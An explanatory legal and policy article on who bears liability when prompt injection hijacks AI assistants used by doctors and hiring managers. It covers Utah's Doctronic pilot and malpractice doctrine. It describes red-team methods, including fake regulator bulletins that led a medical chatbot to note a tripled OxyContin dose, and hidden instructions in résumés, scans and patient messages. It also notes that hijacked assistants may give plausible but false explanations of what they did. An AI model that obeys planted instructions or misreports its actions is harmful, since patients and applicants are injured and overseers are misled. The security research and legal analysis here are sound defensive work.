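# Liability when a hijacked AI assistant misleads a doctor or a hiring manager

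## How an assistant is hijacked and who may have to answer for it

Prompt injection is an attack in which someone places text in an AI system's input and the system obeys that text as an instruction, although its operator never authorised it. The text may be in a web page, an email, a medical letter or a job application. The attack affects large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and most workplace assistants. It can let an outsider steer an assistant's output while the assistant writes as fluently as before. Hospitals and employers use such assistants to prepare decisions that a person then approves. If a doctor or a hiring manager approves a recommendation that an outsider planted, a patient may receive the wrong dose or an applicant may miss out on a job, and a court may have to decide who compensates them. The rules it would apply come mostly from malpractice, product liability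 and employment law, and most of them predate the technology.

### How the attack works

A language model produces text by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it. Suppose a recruiter instructs an AI assistant to score each CV against a list of requirements. For every candidate, the software joins the text of the CV to that instruction and gives the model both as a single sequence. If a candidate has hidden an instruction in the CV to approve it, the model receives that instruction in the same form as the recruiter's and may follow it.

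The CV example comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The article compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which text that a stranger types into a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can prevent SQL injection by fixing in advance which part of a message is command and which is data, so that the database never runs the data. A language model can't enforce that separation because it receives everything as tokens. Developers can label the outside text or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, but these measures only make confusion less likely. David C calls the models "inherently confusable" and thinks there may never be a complete fix.

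The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, called preventing prompt injection impossible in the general case, though he said blocking specific attacks is getting much better. A reader replied under the post that the paper behind this claim concerned jailbreaks, in which users talk a model out of its own safety rules, and that a different kind of model might keep trusted and untrusted text apart. The reader may be right, but current models take in all text as one stream. Whether a safer design is possible also matters legally, because courts judging a product's design often consider whether a safer one was available.

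Injection can be direct or indirect. A direct attacker types the instruction into the assistant. An indirect attacker puts it in a document that somebody else's assistant later reads, and so can reach a system without ever touching it, as the American lawyers Bush and Gray point out in *Prompt Injection Hacking*. Hospitals are exposed to indirect injection because so much of a patient's record comes from elsewhere. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that imported clinical notes or outside documents could contain such instructions. The doctor who then opens the assistant has typed nothing unusual and has no particular reason to be suspicious.

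A hijack also differs from an ordinary AI error, in which a language model states a falsehood without anyone causing it to. Developers call this hallucination, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model that the company released in September, reports separate tests for the two problems. A hallucinated dose and a planted one can look identical on the doctor's screen, but they differ in who can be blamed. If the dose was planted, the people who built, chose or used the assistant can point to an attacker who wanted someone to believe it. If it was hallucinated, blame can fall only on them. An attacker can also pick the target and the moment, so a hospital learns little about the danger from the assistant's error rate in normal use.

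Injection leaves evidence if somebody keeps the original document, but tampering with a model before anyone installs it, which Goh and colleagues call poisoning, may leave no obvious trace.

### Defences in 2026

In a large public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 8,648 attempts succeeded, or about 3%. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. CAISI, the US government centre that helped with the analysis, stresses in its summary, *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, that every model was hijacked at least once.

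In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack counted only if the assistant's final answer gave no sign of it. This condition is realistic because users tend to see only the final answer. Many systems keep a record of each step, but Dziemian and colleagues consider those records too long and complex for people to inspect effectively. A hijacked assistant may also give a plausible but false explanation of what it did.

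Attackers in the competition could see the conversation beforehand and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound on this kind of weakness, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen. The bound holds less well for automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) describes a model that the company trained to attack its other models so that they would learn to resist. In a replica of the competition, this model succeeded in 84% of the scenarios against the older GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI keeps the model in-house, but others could presumably build something similar.

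Newer models do much better. In OpenAI's internal tests, GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of indirect attacks, so about one in 480 succeeded. On a set of attacks from Gray Swan's competitions, the estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would work was 8.5%, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Schneier reproduces figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 of 0.2% for a single attempt and 2.0% within 15. The two companies' figures are not directly comparable, because GPT-5.6 Sol scores 20.0% in the comparison Schneier quotes and 27.0% in OpenAI's. Anthropic calls another model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust to date on the Gray Swan benchmark.

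However, a hospital or employer can't assume that its assistant runs on one of the best models. In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark published in October that covers a range of model families, an average of 19.6% of attack runs compromised the assistant. Settings also matter. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, attackers' success rate against Opus 5 fell from 3.7% to zero only when two extra layers of software were switched on, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. So responsibility for a weak defence could lie with the company that built the assistant or with the customer that left a protection off.

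These tests mostly concern assistants that take harmful actions, such as sending out private data or making a payment, and much of the standard advice has the same focus. David C recommends fixed limits on what the system can do, enforced by ordinary software outside the model. Bush and Gray advise companies not to combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and a channel for sending data out, because removing any one of the three prevents the worst leaks.

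Limits of this kind do little against bad advice. An assistant that misstates a dose needs no outbound channel and no power to prescribe, because the doctor writes the prescription. Goh and colleagues describe clinician approval as the final and most critical layer of defence for high-impact actions, and against false advice it may be the only layer left. Yet the clinician can't see the hidden text. Bush and Gray suggest a measure that fits this problem better, which is to compare the page as a person would see it with the text a machine extracts from it and flag any difference. They warn that invisible text also has innocent uses, for example in scanned documents, so a flag should prompt a review rather than an automatic rejection. A vendor or a hospital's IT department could install such a check, but a doctor in the middle of a clinic could not.

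Official bodies have publicised the risk widely. In May 2026, the American cybersecurity agency and five other agencies from the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance on adopting AI agents carefully (CISA, 2026). David C had already advised that a language model may be a poor choice for a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk. After these warnings, a company that sells or installs an assistant would struggle to convince a court that a hijack was unforeseeable.

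### Two invented examples

In the PATIENT example, a hospital uses an assistant that reads incoming letters and suggests prescriptions. A referral letter from an outside clinic contains hidden text that makes the assistant recommend three times the correct opioid dose. The doctor signs the prescription, and the overdose injures the patient.

In the APPLICANT example, an employer uses an assistant to rank résumés. One résumé contains hidden text that puts it first. The hiring manager relies on the ranking and rejects a better-qualified applicant, who is 55. Bush and Gray cite a study that found such hidden text in about 1% of nearly 200,000 real résumés.

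Five parties appear in both examples. The *attacker* planted the text. In the APPLICANT example, that is probably the candidate who came first. In the PATIENT example, it could be anyone able to alter the letter, and that person may never be identified. The *vendor* makes or sells the assistant, often using a larger AI company's model. The *deployer* is the hospital or employer that uses the assistant. The *professional* is the doctor or hiring manager who acted on the recommendation, and the *injured person* is the patient or the rejected applicant.

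The attacker is the only one who meant to deceive, but may well be the least worth suing because they are unknown, abroad or without money. The injured person then has to seek compensation from the vendor, the hospital or the doctor, who were careless at worst. Each can argue that another was better placed to prevent the harm. The vendor could have screened the letter for hidden text, the hospital could have tested the assistant before using it for prescriptions, and the doctor could have checked the dose.

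### Four branches of law

**Negligence** is carelessness that causes harm. The injured person must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell below the standard of care and thereby caused a loss that the courts compensate. For a professional, the standard is the conduct expected of a reasonably competent professional in the same circumstances, and malpractice is a failure to meet it. In the PATIENT example, the doctor's liability would depend largely on whether a competent doctor would have noticed the tripled dose before signing. The hospital and the vendor can also be negligent themselves, for instance by ignoring a known kind of attack. The rejected applicant has a weaker negligence claim, since courts are reluctant to award damages for carelessness that leads only to the loss of money or an opportunity.

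**Vicarious liability** makes an employer pay for wrongs that its employees commit in the course of their work, even if the employer itself did nothing wrong. A patient can therefore sue the hospital over the doctor's negligence, and the hospital usually has more money to pay damages. If the doctor met the standard of care, the hospital isn't vicariously liable, and the patient has to show that the hospital itself was at fault. Many doctors in American hospitals are independent contractors, so the hospital isn't automatically liable for them, although courts make exceptions where it presented them to patients as its own staff. The assistant doesn't count as an employee, because software can't commit a legal wrong for which the hospital could be liable.

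**Product liability** makes a product's maker, and sometimes its seller, legally responsible for injuries caused by a defect. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the law requires, and American courts look for defects in its manufacture, design and warnings. Under strict product liability, the injured person does not have to prove carelessness, but American claims about design and warnings often depend on whether the maker's choices were reasonable, which brings them close to negligence. The patient could argue that an assistant that follows instructions in a referral letter has an unsafe design, or that the vendor failed to warn the hospital. American courts have not settled whether software is a product, while the European Union's new rules expressly include it. Even where software counts as a product, product liability does little for the applicant, because it mainly covers bodily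 injury and property damage.

**Employment discrimination** law forbids employers to disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or age, and American federal law on age protects workers aged 40 and over. A claimant can try to prove either intent or disparate impact, which means that a practice has an unequal effect on a protected group, regardless of intent. The APPLICANT example does not fit either route neatly. The hidden text would have lowered a 30-year-old's ranking too, and being 55 and better qualified does not by itself make a rejection unlawful. The applicant would need evidence that age played a part, perhaps because the assistant tends to rank older people lower even without tampering. Bush and Gray see possible liability where a compromised tool produces a disparate impact, but a single trick résumé is far from enough to show one.

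No court appears to have ruled on a case in which a hijacked assistant misled a clinician or hiring manager. Bush and Gray, who surveyed the legal developments in July 2026, list no such judgment, but they describe two disputes about prompt injection. In May 2026 a Brazilian labour court fined two lawyers R$84,000, about $16,500, for hiding text in a petition to steer the AI system that helps the court's judges draft decisions. The system detected the text and nobody acted on it. Even so, the court held that planting it breached the lawyers' duties. In the American case, OpenEvidence v. Doximity, a medical information company accused a competitor of using typed prompts to extract its trade secrets. OpenEvidence later dropped the trade secret claim, and the rest of the case was on hold for mediation at the time of the survey. Both disputes concern the alleged attacker's conduct. Lawyers can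 so far only infer who should bear a loss when a vendor, a deployer and a professional all failed to stop an attack, using rulings on other subjects such as faulty software, biased hiring tools and crimes by strangers.

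## The prescribing chatbot that wrote a tripled opioid dose into a doctor's note

The closest real event to the PATIENT example took place in January 2026, when security researchers got a medical chatbot to recommend three times the usual dose of an opioid in a note intended for a doctor. They were running a test and did not request or fill any prescription, and nobody has reported harm to a patient. The chatbot's maker, Doctronic, had just begun a pilot in Utah in which its AI renews prescriptions. The chatbot and the pilot work differently, and Utah's legal concessions cover only the pilot.

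### Utah's renewal pilot

American states generally let only licensed professionals prescribe. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can offer a company a temporary exception while the state studies the results. Officials call this a regulatory sandbox. The office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, a New York startup, in October 2025. Doctronic's service went live that December, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*, and the state announced it in January.

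The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed text despite its title, describes how the chatbot renews prescriptions. A Utah resident opens an account, proves their identity and uploads a photo of the medicine's label or bottle. The software looks up the current prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription network. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent illness, and either renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new medicine, change a dose or renew a controlled substance, the legal category that includes opioids. The original list of 192 drugs still included some that are dangerous at the wrong dose, such as blood thinners and diabetes tablets.

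Doctronic makes the assistant, runs the service and employs the doctors who check the results, so it is both vendor and deployer. When a hospital buys an assistant from another company, the two are likely to blame each other for an injury. An injured patient would face less of that with Doctronic. But Doctronic wants the AI to work alone, and its own employees judge whether it is ready.

### Mindgard's test

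Mindgard is a London-based company that sells tools for finding security weaknesses in AI systems, so it benefits when such weaknesses get attention. On 9 January it tested Doctronic's free public chatbot, which answers health questions. Users can also book a video visit with a doctor, which cost $39 when Doctronic applied to join the sandbox. Before the visit, the doctor receives the system's summary of the conversation in a SOAP note, a standard medical form for recording a patient's complaint, the findings, an assessment and a plan.

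Mindgard's *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*, published on 3 March, describes how testers gave the chatbot a bulletin from a made-up regulator. The bulletin announced that the standard dose of OxyContin, a slow-release form of the opioid oxycodone, was now 30 mg every 12 hours. That is triple the typical level for most adults. The testers then played a patient with chronic back pain who asked only for the standard dose. The chatbot's note recommended starting the patient on 30 mg every 12 hours. Other fake bulletins led the chatbot to repeat a vaccine conspiracy theory and to recommend methamphetamine for social withdrawal.

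The opioid result matters most here because the note might not look suspicious to the doctor reading it. A doctor would be wary of a patient who demanded a large dose of OxyContin, but this note presented the dose as the AI's own assessment, and the patient seemed to have asked for nothing unusual. The dose is also plausible, since OxyContin comes in 30 mg tablets and some long-term patients take that much, but it is dangerous for someone new to opioids. A doctor who stopped to think about the dose should notice the error, but Mindgard found that doctors were available within 10 to 15 minutes of booking, which leaves little time to study a note. Malpractice law would determine whether missing the error counts as negligence.

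The system also stored the note and fed it into the same patient's later sessions as medical history. A second doctor could therefore see the false dose without seeing the conversation that produced it.

Mindgard used its own test accounts and did not interfere with any real consultation. The test therefore showed that a false dose could get into a note for a doctor, but not whether a doctor would have prescribed it.

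This case also differs from the PATIENT example because the supposed patient typed the false bulletin, which made it a direct injection. A real patient who did the same to obtain opioids and then overdosed would probably have a weak claim against the doctor, having deceived them. Mindgard also suggests that someone could prepare a conversation for another member of the household who does not know about the tampering. That patient would be innocent, but the doctor could not easily tell from the note which of the two had happened.

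Mindgard sent Doctronic its findings on 23 January, and an employee replied that she had passed them to an internal team. Two days later Mindgard received an automated message that its support request had been closed. Mindgard wrote again on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish, and the request was again closed automatically. If a similar attack later injured someone, a lawyer could use these dates to argue that Doctronic knew of the weakness.

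### The replies from Doctronic and Utah

Doctronic does not deny that its chatbot produced the text. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, its co-chief executive Matt Pavelle argued that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. He said that in the Utah pilot, the medicine comes from the patient's records, the AI can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed, and the software checks doses against outside databases. A chatbot might be manipulated into tripling a dose, he said, but the rest of the program wouldn't carry it out. Mindgard's founder, Peter Garraghan, responded that his company could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed.

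This is a good answer if Doctronic built the pilot as Pavelle described, because the limits would then be outside the model, as David C advises. The signed agreement supports Pavelle's account of what the pilot is allowed to do, but it doesn't prove that the software stays within those limits.

The answer is weaker for the service that Mindgard tested. Pavelle told Axios, for *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds*, that Doctronic excludes controlled substances from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or note. That would stop the OxyContin prescription but not a false dose of a blood thinner, which is not a controlled substance. Pavelle also said that a licensed physician reviews every prescription nationwide before authorising it, but in a video visit that physician has just read the note. The company was relying on the doctor to catch an error that its own system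 had presented as a recommendation.

Utah's officials took a similar view of the pilot. About three months after the launch, the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status update on its page *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incident to it. The office had reviewed the security findings and concluded that the pilot's protections "substantially limit the likelihood of harm to typical users". This is reassuring about ordinary patients, but it does not cover a user who plants a false bulletin.

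The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) had a broader complaint. In a letter of 20 April, signed by 11 of its 14 members, it urged the state to suspend the programme immediately. The members objected that the state had not consulted them and that patients who keep renewing a medicine without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for years. The next day the state refused to halt the pilot, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*. The board has since set up a working group that discusses new proposals with the office.

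### What Utah promised not to enforce

*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026) summarises the agreement as a promise by the state not to enforce its unprofessional conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to the contract. The Utah office's agreement with Doctronic is a little more specific. The licensing division agrees not to enforce the rules on "unlawful conduct", which include the ban on practising without a licence, against the company. For the doctors whose names appear on the renewals, it also agrees not to enforce the rules on unprofessional conduct.

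The promise to doctors applies only if the doctor relies on the AI solely by being the named prescriber and does not deal directly with the patient or another health care provider. A doctor who examines each renewal before it goes out arguably does more than that, so the promise may not cover them. It fits the later stages better, when the AI sends renewals to the pharmacy by itself. A doctor could then be named on a renewal they never looked at and not risk discipline from the state.

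The Doctronic agreement suspends enforcement of the licensing standards for the responsible doctors, though the standards remain on the books. But the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* assures patients that these standards are "untouched".

The agreement doesn't protect anyone from being sued. It preserves every legal remedy for people harmed by Doctronic's AI, and the state's promise covers only action by the licensing division. A court might treat Doctronic's compliance with the state's conditions as evidence of reasonable care, but the agreement doesn't make compliance a defence, and it expressly disclaims state endorsement of the product. It also excludes everything else Doctronic offers on its website, so the pilot gives no legal relief for the public chatbot or the video visits, where Mindgard's note would have gone.

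The agreement's cybersecurity section is mostly about leaks of confidential data. It requires Doctronic to keep test systems separate, maintain enough server capacity, manage its equipment and verify the integrity of its software and information. These measures would do little about a false instruction in a patient's message. In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic also promises automated monitoring of all patient interactions, including review by a language model.

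### From full review to spot checks

Human review in the pilot becomes lighter as the AI handles more cases. Utah used a similar design for Nolla Health, whose AI received permission in October 2026 to diagnose mild acne and issue first prescriptions for it. Nolla's AI makes a bigger medical decision than Doctronic's, because no doctor has chosen the treatment beforehand. But the drugs are much less dangerous. They are creams and gels such as tretinoin and azelaic acid, and the system must turn away or refer minors, pregnant patients and people with severe acne.

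Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that doctors will review Nolla's prescriptions in three stages. The details in this comparison come from the Doctronic agreement and the office's FAQ.

| Stage | Doctronic: renewals | Nolla: new acne prescriptions |
|---|---|---|
| Before the pharmacy receives the prescription | A doctor reviews every renewal for the first 250 patients | Two independent doctors must approve every prescription |
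| After the prescription has gone out | Doctors review every decision for the next 1,000 patients | Doctors review decisions each week |
| Long term | Doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month | Doctors review at least 10% each month, plus every reported adverse event or clinical disagreement |
| Score needed to leave the first stage | The agreement names measures but no minimum score | At least 95% agreement with doctors and no missed safety stops |

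Utah later tightened Doctronic's first stage. The company must now reach 250 prescriptions within each group of medicines before that group can advance, and the office must approve each advance. The state also took two drugs off the list. In July 2026, ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, an Associated Press story, reported that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. The original term ran until October 2026, and any extension required a new decision by the office.

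The pilot's early results show how much the missing score matters. Over the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Another company in the sandbox, Legion Health, needs more than 98% agreement in its first 250 cases. Doctronic would have missed that threshold if the two companies count agreement in the same way. But in slides for the medical board, the State of Utah described most of the disagreements as mild in risk and noted that doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. Doctronic's own doctors supplied the data, and the state has since started an independent evaluation.

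All these figures measure how the AI performs with ordinary patients. An assistant could agree with doctors 99% of the time and still obey the first malicious instruction it receives, and the agreement rate will not reveal this unless somebody attacks the assistant during the first stage. But the office says outside firms will stress-test the protections in Nolla-type pilots, which could fill the gap if the tests include prompt injection.

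Later review is also poorly suited to catching a single attack. Reviewing a sample of renewals can reveal a pattern of ordinary errors and lead to a correction, but an attacker may need to succeed only once. In Doctronic's final stage, a hijacked renewal would have at most a one in ten chance of being in the monthly sample. A doctor who finds the problem after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy may be too late to prevent the injury. The advocacy group Public Citizen objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review in such pilots becomes "episodic rather than continuous". The pharmacist might still stop a hijacked renewal, because Doctronic must label each AI renewal and give pharmacists a direct line to its doctors.

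Nolla's pilot does have a stronger emergency safeguard. The company must report a severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the system then returns to full human review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also bars the company from disclaiming liability in its user terms for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. The Doctronic agreement, as signed, preserved patients' remedies but contained no such ban. The office now describes the ban and a duty to insure or self-insure against the AI's errors as general conditions of its pilots.

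### Experiments with medical advice

Mindgard tested one product and published selected conversations. *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of three small commercial models (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) in scripted conversations with an imaginary patient. Across 12 scenarios, the attack promoted treatments such as red ginseng for diabetes and oxycodone for a tension headache. In the most extreme scenario, it promoted thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea.

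The researchers ran each scenario six times per model, three with an attack and three without, for a total of 216 conversations. Each conversation had six turns. In each attack, the researchers' software added a hidden instruction to the patient's message at the third turn. Some instructions used the patient's details to make a poorly supported treatment sound sensible, while others supplied invented studies or guidelines. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the model gave the unsafe recommendation at the fourth turn.

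The models did so in 102 of the 108 attacked conversations and in 4 of the 108 controls. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini did so in every attacked conversation. Claude did so in 30 of 36, and refused to recommend thalidomide in all three attempts. In 75 of the 108 attacked conversations, the models were still giving the bad advice at the sixth turn, after the patient had asked about safety. The sixth-turn figure needs some caution for opioids, because the models also repeated mildly inappropriate advice in 10 of the 36 opioid conversations without an attack.

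Lee and colleagues then tried the thalidomide scenario on the leading models of October 2025, with five attacked runs each. The attack succeeded in all five runs against GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in four of five against Claude Sonnet 4.5. None of the models recommended the drug in the control runs. The attack clearly worked, but five runs per model are too few to measure how often it succeeds. A model that failed 80% of the time would fail all five runs in about a third of such tests, so the results don't establish that Claude was safer.

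These success rates are far above the roughly 3% in the Gray Swan competition, probably partly because of where the instruction was placed. Competitors there had to plant it in outside material, and in most scenarios the assistant's answer also had to hide the attack. Lee and colleagues put it in the patient's own message. For the leading models, they simulated malicious code in the patient's browser that changed the message before it left the computer. Developers can train a model to disregard instructions in a referral letter, but the model is supposed to do what its user asks. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about the PATIENT example than the headline figure of 94% suggests.

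It also raises a different question of responsibility. The hospital can control which browser extensions staff install on its computers, but neither the hospital nor the AI company may be able to detect the altered message on a patient's own phone.

Models have also changed since the study. OpenAI and Anthropic report much better resistance in 2026, although their tests mostly concern harmful actions and may not carry over fully to medical advice. The study also included no clinicians. Almost any doctor would reject thalidomide for a pregnant patient, so the extreme scenario mainly shows a danger to people who use a chatbot alone. Subtler harmful advice is more likely to get past a professional, and Lee and colleagues warn that it can be hard to distinguish from a model's normal output. Measuring how often human reviewers catch such errors would require separate experiments.

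An earlier study came closer to a hospital's situation because the attack could arrive inside a patient's file. *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology* (Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues, 2025) reports 594 attacks on four models that can read images, using medical images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers. The attacks put instructions to ignore the tumour either in the accompanying text or in the image itself, sometimes in tiny or very faint letters. GPT-4o missed 22% of the tumours without an attack and 89% with one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miss rate rose from 17% to 57%. Faint lettering made the attack much less effective against the two Claude models, but GPT-4o and Reka Core followed it about as often as large, clear text.

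These were models from 2024, and the patients were again not at risk. But the route is realistic, since hospitals routinely receive scans from outside radiologists on discs or through shared servers. The researchers also tried a defence similar to Doctronic's automated monitoring, in which a second copy of the model checked for malicious content and could replace the first answer. It did not significantly help GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus or Reka Core. The researchers recommended that human experts double-check critical decisions. A radiologist who looks at the scan itself, and not just at the AI's description of it, can still see the tumour even if they can't see the hidden words.

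## The doctor who follows the advice: malpractice law and mock trials

In the PATIENT example, the doctor signs a prescription for three times the correct opioid dose because a hijacked assistant recommended it. To win a malpractice case, the patient must prove duty, breach, causation and damage. Courts have decided few cases about medical AI of any kind, but researchers have tested hypothetical cases on mock jurors, who judged doctors less harshly for following AI advice than some legal scholars had predicted.

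### The four elements

The doctor owes the patient a duty of care, and using an assistant doesn't transfer that duty to the software or its vendor. According to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*, most legal experts hold the human professional responsible for the final decision when an AI system only makes a suggestion. Doctors seem to expect this. In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), an interview study of ten physicians, one prescriber said "it's still 100% on me". A licensing body can also discipline a doctor for careless prescribing, even when nobody sues. Utah's promise to the doctors in Doctronic's pilot was a limited exception to that power.

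The damage is the patient's injury from the overdose. If a pharmacist had questioned and stopped the prescription, the doctor would have been just as careless, but the patient would have had no injury to sue over.

To prove causation, the patient must show that proper care would probably have prevented the injury. This is simple for a tripled dose, since a doctor who checked it would have prescribed less. The harm must also have been foreseeable. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, explains that English courts require only the general kind of error to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. On that approach, it may be enough that an AI system could foreseeably recommend a wrong dose, even if the doctor never imagined hidden text in a referral letter. A court would still have to consider whether the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation.

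Most of the argument would be about breach, and medical experts would supply most of the evidence. In the United States, each side hires its own experts and the jury decides whose account of competent practice to believe. Courts in some states compare the doctor's conduct with customary practice, and courts in others with what a reasonable doctor would have done. German courts appoint an independent expert, whose opinion often decides the case. Most American claims settle before trial, but the settlements depend partly on what each side expects a jury would decide.

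In the PATIENT example, the patient's expert would testify that competent doctors check an opioid dose against the patient's history. The doctor's expert would have little to say in reply, because the assistant's recommendation explains the mistake but doesn't make the dose safer. The defence would be somewhat stronger if the dose were more plausible, like the 30 mg of OxyContin in Mindgard's test.

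### A false lab result that looks normal

Now suppose the hidden text changes the assistant's summary of the patient's blood tests instead of the dose. The summary reports stable kidney function, although the results have been worsening for months. The doctor prescribes an ordinary dose of morphine. The patient's failing kidneys clear morphine's breakdown products too slowly, and the patient suffers an overdose.

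Because nothing about this prescription looks wrong, the experts would disagree about whether a competent doctor opens the original lab results or relies on the summary. The doctor could argue that the hospital bought the assistant so that staff would not have to read everything. The patient could answer that the results were one click away and that kidney function matters when prescribing morphine.

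American judges sometimes express this kind of trade-off with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a 1947 case about a barge. Skipping a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose opening the lab results takes $2 worth of the doctor's time, and skipping it leads to a $500,000 injury once in 50,000 prescriptions. P × L is then $10, which is more than the $2 burden, so skipping the lab results is negligent under the formula.

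These figures are invented, but they show why proving that prompt injection is rare would not help the doctor much. The same check of the lab results also catches hallucinations and copying mistakes, so P includes the risk from all of them. But malpractice courts seldom calculate risk this way and largely leave the weighing of risks to the profession.

A jury would also see the evidence already knowing about the injury. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to persuade jurors to excuse a missed abnormality once somebody has pointed it out to them. Jurors would probably find it just as hard to excuse a doctor for missing a series of worsening kidney results once they had seen it enlarged on a courtroom screen.

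### Eight combinations of advice and response

Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019), in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, imagine a cancer patient whose doctor receives an AI recommendation about a chemotherapy dose. The advice can be standard or nonstandard, and correct or wrong for this patient, and the doctor can follow or reject it, which gives eight combinations. The table shows the likely result of each under existing American law, assuming that a doctor who rejects the advice gives the other dose.

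| The AI's advice | The doctor follows it | The doctor rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard and correct | No injury, no liability | Injury, liability likely |
| Standard but wrong | Injury, liability unlikely | No injury, no liability |
| Nonstandard and correct | No injury, no liability | Injury, liability unlikely |
| Nonstandard and wrong | Injury, liability likely | No injury, no liability |

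The doctor is likely to be liable in only two of the eight cases, the ones where the doctor departed from standard care and the patient was worse off for it, regardless of what the AI recommended. Price and colleagues therefore concluded, as quoted in AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*, that the legally safest way to use medical AI is as a "confirmatory tool". They regarded this as a drawback, because a doctor who only uses AI to confirm standard care gets no benefit when the AI's advice is better than standard care.

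A doctor who follows the advice to triple the opioid dose is likely to be liable, because the dose is nonstandard and wrong. The false kidney summary leads to treatment that looks standard, so a doctor who relies on it probably has a defence. An attacker who wants a doctor to act on false advice has good reason to make it look standard. That appearance also protects the doctor in court, so the patient would have to rely on a claim against the hospital or the vendor.

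However, the table assumes that the doctor has the patient's facts right, and a hijacked summary can misstate them. A dose of morphine that is standard for a patient with healthy kidneys is dangerous for one whose kidneys are failing. A court would probably judge the prescription by the facts a competent doctor would have found, so the doctor's defence still depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the summary.

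The law could also become more favourable to doctors who follow AI. If enough doctors rely on a particular tool, following its nonstandard advice could become an accepted practice, and American courts generally protect a doctor who follows the practice of a respectable minority. But that protection would be unlikely to cover a dose that contradicts both the drug's label and the patient's history.

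### When an English doctor must defer to a machine

English law starts from *Bolam*, a 1957 case in which a patient was badly injured during electroconvulsive therapy given without relaxant drugs or restraint. Doctors at the time disagreed about these precautions. The court held that a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice as proper, and the patient lost. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords made clear that the accepted practice must also have a logical basis.

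If many doctors routinely sign AI-drafted prescriptions after a quick glance, a doctor who does the same might have a defence under *Bolam*. But a judge could reject the practice as illogical under *Bolitho*, especially when checking a dose takes seconds and an overdose can kill.

Berz concludes that doctors currently have no general duty to defer to a machine that performs better than the average doctor. In Berz's view, such a duty could arise if the tool is lawful and suitable for the patient, if a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed it, and if the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation. Even then, the doctor could depart from the advice for a good clinical reason.

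The same endorsement helps a doctor who follows the tool and turns out to be wrong. Berz considers it reasonable, as a starting point, to rely on an endorsed system. The doctor loses this protection by using the tool for something it wasn't designed for, ignoring its instructions for use or overlooking evidence that contradicts its advice. If the stakes are high and the tool gives no intelligible reason for its advice, the doctor may have to investigate further.

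Berz writes about systems that analyse scans and other clinical data, and expressly excludes generative AI such as report summarisers, so applying the argument to the PATIENT example extends it. Berz wants doctors to be able to question a recommendation by looking at the reasons for it, but this fits the example badly because a hijacked assistant can supply a convincing false reason. A doctor would do better to compare the recommendation with something the assistant didn't write, such as the drug's label or the original lab report.

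### The hospital's own negligence

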